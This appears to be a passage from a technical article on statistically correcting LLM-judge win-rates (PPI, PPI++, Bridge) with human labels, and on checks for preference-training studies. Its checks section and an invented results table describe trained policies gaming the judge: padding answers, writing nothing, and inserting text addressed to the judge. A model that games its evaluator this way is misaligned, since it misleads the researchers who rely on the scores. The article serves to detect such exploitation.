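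Unlike the inverted formula, PPI can be wrong when its labels come from prompts with a different true win-rate, even if the judge's error rates are the same. Suppose a judge has q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, and researchers reuse labels from an old set of prompts where the policy won 25% of comparisons. The judge overstated the win-rate by 20 points on those prompts. On new prompts where the policy wins 50%, it overstates the win-rate by only 10 points, so PPI would subtract too much and return 40%. The inverted formula would return the correct 50%. In a training study, labeling a random sample of the final comparisons and using PPI++ is usually safer than assuming constant error rates.

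The usual formulas also assume that earlier votes don't affect which comparisons researchers label. A leaderboard that sends more voters to closely matched models breaks this assumption. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a version of the formulas for that case.

### Tests on human votes

Lee and colleagues tested the inverted formula with real votes on six older Chatbot Arena models, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 10% of the comparisons for calibration. Over 100 random splits, the 95% intervals contained the human win-rate 95% to 99% of the time. The intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, which is too wide for comparing most alignment methods.

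Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared several corrections on newer models. They used Chatbot Arena votes on Claude Opus 4 against each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B, with 414 to 494 comparisons per pairing. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges. In each of 1,000 random splits, they used 10% of the votes, about 41 to 49, as the labeled sample and checked whether a 90% interval contained the win-rate from all the votes.

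| Estimator | Share of intervals containing the human win-rate | Average width in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | From 0% to nearly 100% | – |
| Inverted formula | 100% | 76–96 |
| PPI | Slightly above 90% | 35–44 |
| PPI++ | Close to 90% | 27–30 |

The uncorrected intervals never contained the human win-rate for GPT-4o-mini on the Gemini 2.5 Pro pairing or for either judge on the Qwen pairing. For GPT-5.2 on the Gemini 2.5 Pro pairing, they nearly always did, because the two kinds of mistake happened to cancel. The inverted formula's intervals always contained the human win-rate, but an interval 76 points wide is almost no help in telling which model is better.

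PPI++ was clearly the best of these corrections, and Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples no standard estimator is more precise for win-or-loss verdicts. But the judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The usual formula gives a 90% interval about 23 to 26 points wide for 41 to 49 human votes alone. The corrected intervals were no narrower, so the judges' verdicts added little or no precision.

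The judge's estimated error rates also changed with the opponent. GPT-4o-mini's specificity was 0.74 when Claude faced Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.44 when Claude faced Qwen. Each estimate comes from only about 25 losses, so chance may explain part of the gap. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers an estimator that includes the judge's error rates and can let them vary between groups of answers.

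### Modeling how a judge differs from people

PPI corrects an average without showing why the judge and people disagree. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, model the disagreement itself. Their framework, Bridge, assumes that each comparison has an underlying human preference score, and that the judge's score is a distorted version of it:

$$z_{\text{judge}} = \beta\, z_{\text{human}} + \gamma \cdot x$$

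Here x contains features of the comparison, such as the difference in length or in bold text. The coefficients γ measure how much more the judge rewards each feature than people do, and β measures how strongly the judge's score responds to human preference.

Researchers can't observe the human score directly, so Bridge estimates it from the judge's verdicts. They first find the probability that the judge gives each verdict, either from the model's word probabilities or by asking it repeatedly (50 times in this study) and counting. They convert that probability into a score, z_judge, which is the log-odds when there are only two verdicts. They then estimate β and γ by regression on a small set of human labels, and calculate the human score as (z_judge − γ·x)/β.

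Suppose a judge gives the policy's answer an 80% chance of being better. Its score is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If β = 2 and the features don't matter, the human score is 0.69, which corresponds to a 67% chance that a person prefers the answer. If the answer has more bold text than the baseline's and this added 0.5 to the judge's score, the human score is 0.44 and the chance falls to 61%.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with six judges, including GPT-4.1, on 5,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons and 2,780 graded answers from BigGen Bench. They fitted it with 20 to 320 human labels. Even without any features, Bridge predicted human judgments more accurately than the raw verdicts did, and its probabilities were better calibrated. A plain logistic regression on the judge's probabilities also improved on the raw verdicts, but Bridge did clearly better on BigGen Bench.

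With features included, all six judges on Chatbot Arena rewarded bold text more than voters did, but rewarded length and creativity less. The length result can be consistent with the evidence that judges favor long answers, because voters may favor them even more. A judge can also give too much credit to padding in a test that holds content constant, and still give too little to long answers that are informative. In that case, removing all credit for length would move the win-rate further from human preference. Maia Polo and colleagues describe the coefficients for these features as associations because they didn't change the answers experimentally.

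Averaging Bridge's predictions gives a corrected win-rate, but only if its model of the judge's distortions is right. The Bridge paper considers this the main limitation. PPI++ doesn't need that assumption, and it can use Bridge's predictions in place of raw verdicts. Better predictions narrow the interval, and poor ones don't bias it as long as the labels used to fit Bridge are separate from those used for the correction. *DIAL* (2026) also estimates human preferences for individual answers from a few human comparisons, which is more useful for choosing between answers than for reporting one win-rate.

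### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on all unbiased corrections of this kind. Let ρ be the correlation between human and judge verdicts on the same comparisons, again with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, a correction can make the labeled sample worth at most

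$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times as many human labels. In the example with 500 labels for method B, ρ² is 0.30, so the labels are worth at most about 720. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of human preferences in a set of chatbot comparisons. If its accuracy were the same on wins and losses and the policy won half the time, ρ² would be 0.13. A study would then need about 13% fewer human labels, which might not justify the extra analysis.

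The main theorem concerns judges that are no more accurate than the model they evaluate. For a win-rate, this means the judge agrees with people on at least half of the comparisons, but its agreement rate is no higher than the policy's win-rate. In that case ρ² can't exceed one half, so the correction saves at most half the human labels.

For example, suppose people prefer the policy's answer on 90 of 100 prompts, and the judge agrees with them on 90 of the 100. In the best case for the correction, the judge's ten mistakes are all missed wins, so it reports 20 losses, of which 10 are false. This gives a ρ² of 0.44 and a factor of 1.8. If the mistakes include false wins, the correlation is lower.

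High agreement alone doesn't guarantee any saving. If people prefer the policy in 90% of comparisons, and a judge chooses at random but picks the policy 90% of the time, the judge agrees with people on 82% of prompts and gives the right win-rate. But its verdicts contain no information about which comparisons the policy wins, so ρ is zero.

A policy close to the baseline doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because any useful judge agrees with people more than 50% of the time, but the general bound still applies. At a 50% win-rate, a judge that is equally accurate whichever answer people prefer can save more than half the labels only if it is right more than 85.4% of the time. The inverted formula starts to beat human votes alone at the same threshold. Few judges are likely to agree with single human votes that often. On MT-Bench, the best possible judge would match at most 89% of them,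 which would cut the number of labels needed by a factor of about 2.6.

Dorner and colleagues found that, for some models, adding GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench would have made a set of labels as informative as one almost twice as large, but the gain was never greater. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of plain verdicts helped somewhat. Dorner and colleagues expect judges to reduce the number of labels needed by more where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

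Estimating a win-rate near 50% to within 2.5 points, at 95% confidence, takes about 1,540 human votes. With a judge that halves the number of votes needed, it still takes about 770.

### Checks for a training study

A corrected win-rate shows how large the judge's error was, but not what caused it or what the voters missed. Further checks can help, though each has gaps.

Human votes on the final policy are the most important check, because they can reveal exploitation of the proxy that nobody predicted. Raters shouldn't know which model wrote each answer. To compare two training methods, researchers can have raters choose directly between the two policies' answers, so the result doesn't depend on the baseline. Votes don't reflect errors that raters can't detect in the time they have, so medical or legal answers need expert raters.

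A held-out judge from another model family can show when a policy leads because it resembles the labeling judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) uses agents and judges from a single family, and lists repeating the study with another family as its most valuable follow-up. However, a lower win-rate from the second judge doesn't prove that the policy exploited the first, because ordinary judging errors also pull win-rates toward 50%. The second judge can also share the first one's weaknesses, as with the invented refusals.

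Judging every pair in both orders removes the advantage a response gets from its position, but not errors that stay the same in both orders. Researchers can also report the share of verdicts that change when the order is swapped.

Reporting answer lengths takes little effort and would have revealed both the medical policy whose answers nearly tripled in length and the policy that learned to write nothing. A mix of very long and empty answers can have an ordinary average length, so it is useful to report the median and the share of empty answers too. Length figures can't show whether the extra text helps, but reporting the length-controlled win-rate next to the raw one at least shows how much the result depends on whether it does.

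Capability benchmarks reveal lost knowledge or skills. For example, one policy with a 97.9% win-rate had lost 5 points of accuracy. These benchmarks don't measure preference. They should include writing tasks, because a policy that no longer writes usable answers can still do well on multiple-choice tests.

Finally, someone has to read some of the answers. If 5% of a policy's answers contain a trick, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one. If only 1% do, the chance is 39%, so it makes sense to read some of the highest-scoring answers as well. Readers easily notice refusals, repetition and text addressed to the judge, but they may overlook a plausible false claim.

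### An example of a results table

These invented results continue the example of methods A and B. Each method's policy is compared with the same baseline, whose median answer length is 180 words. The judge that labeled the training data decides 5,500 comparisons per method with the two answers in random order, then decides them again with the order reversed to measure how often its verdict changes. People vote on a random 500 of those comparisons, and the first row covers the other 5,000.

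| Measure | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Win-rate, labeling judge | 53.0% | 61.4% |
| Win-rate, held-out judge from another family | 53% | 49% |
| Win-rate, 500 human votes | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Corrected win-rate (PPI++), 95% interval | 55% (51–59%) | 49% (45–53%) |
| Labeling judge's sensitivity and specificity | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.90, 0.63 |
| Verdicts that flip with the order | 11% | 18% |
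| Median answer length | 190 words | 310 words |
| Length-controlled win-rate, labeling judge | 52% | 54% |
| Change in benchmark accuracy | +0.2 points | −1.9 points |
| Answers with text aimed at the judge | 0 of 100 read | 6 of 100 read |

B leads A by 8 points under the labeling judge, but after correction A leads by 6, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 11 points if the samples are independent. The order reverses because the judge has low specificity for B, counting more than a third of B's losses as wins. B's answers are longer, and six of them address the judge, which suggests what the policy learned to exploit. B's corrected interval includes 50%, so it is unclear whether B is better or worse than the baseline.

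Human votes account for most of the cost. The 1,000 votes would cost $3,000 at the $3 per comparison that Szymanski and colleagues paid their experts. The labeling judge's 22,000 verdicts would cost about $92 at the highest price that Lushtaku and colleagues recorded. Halving the width of the corrected intervals would take about 4,000 human votes.
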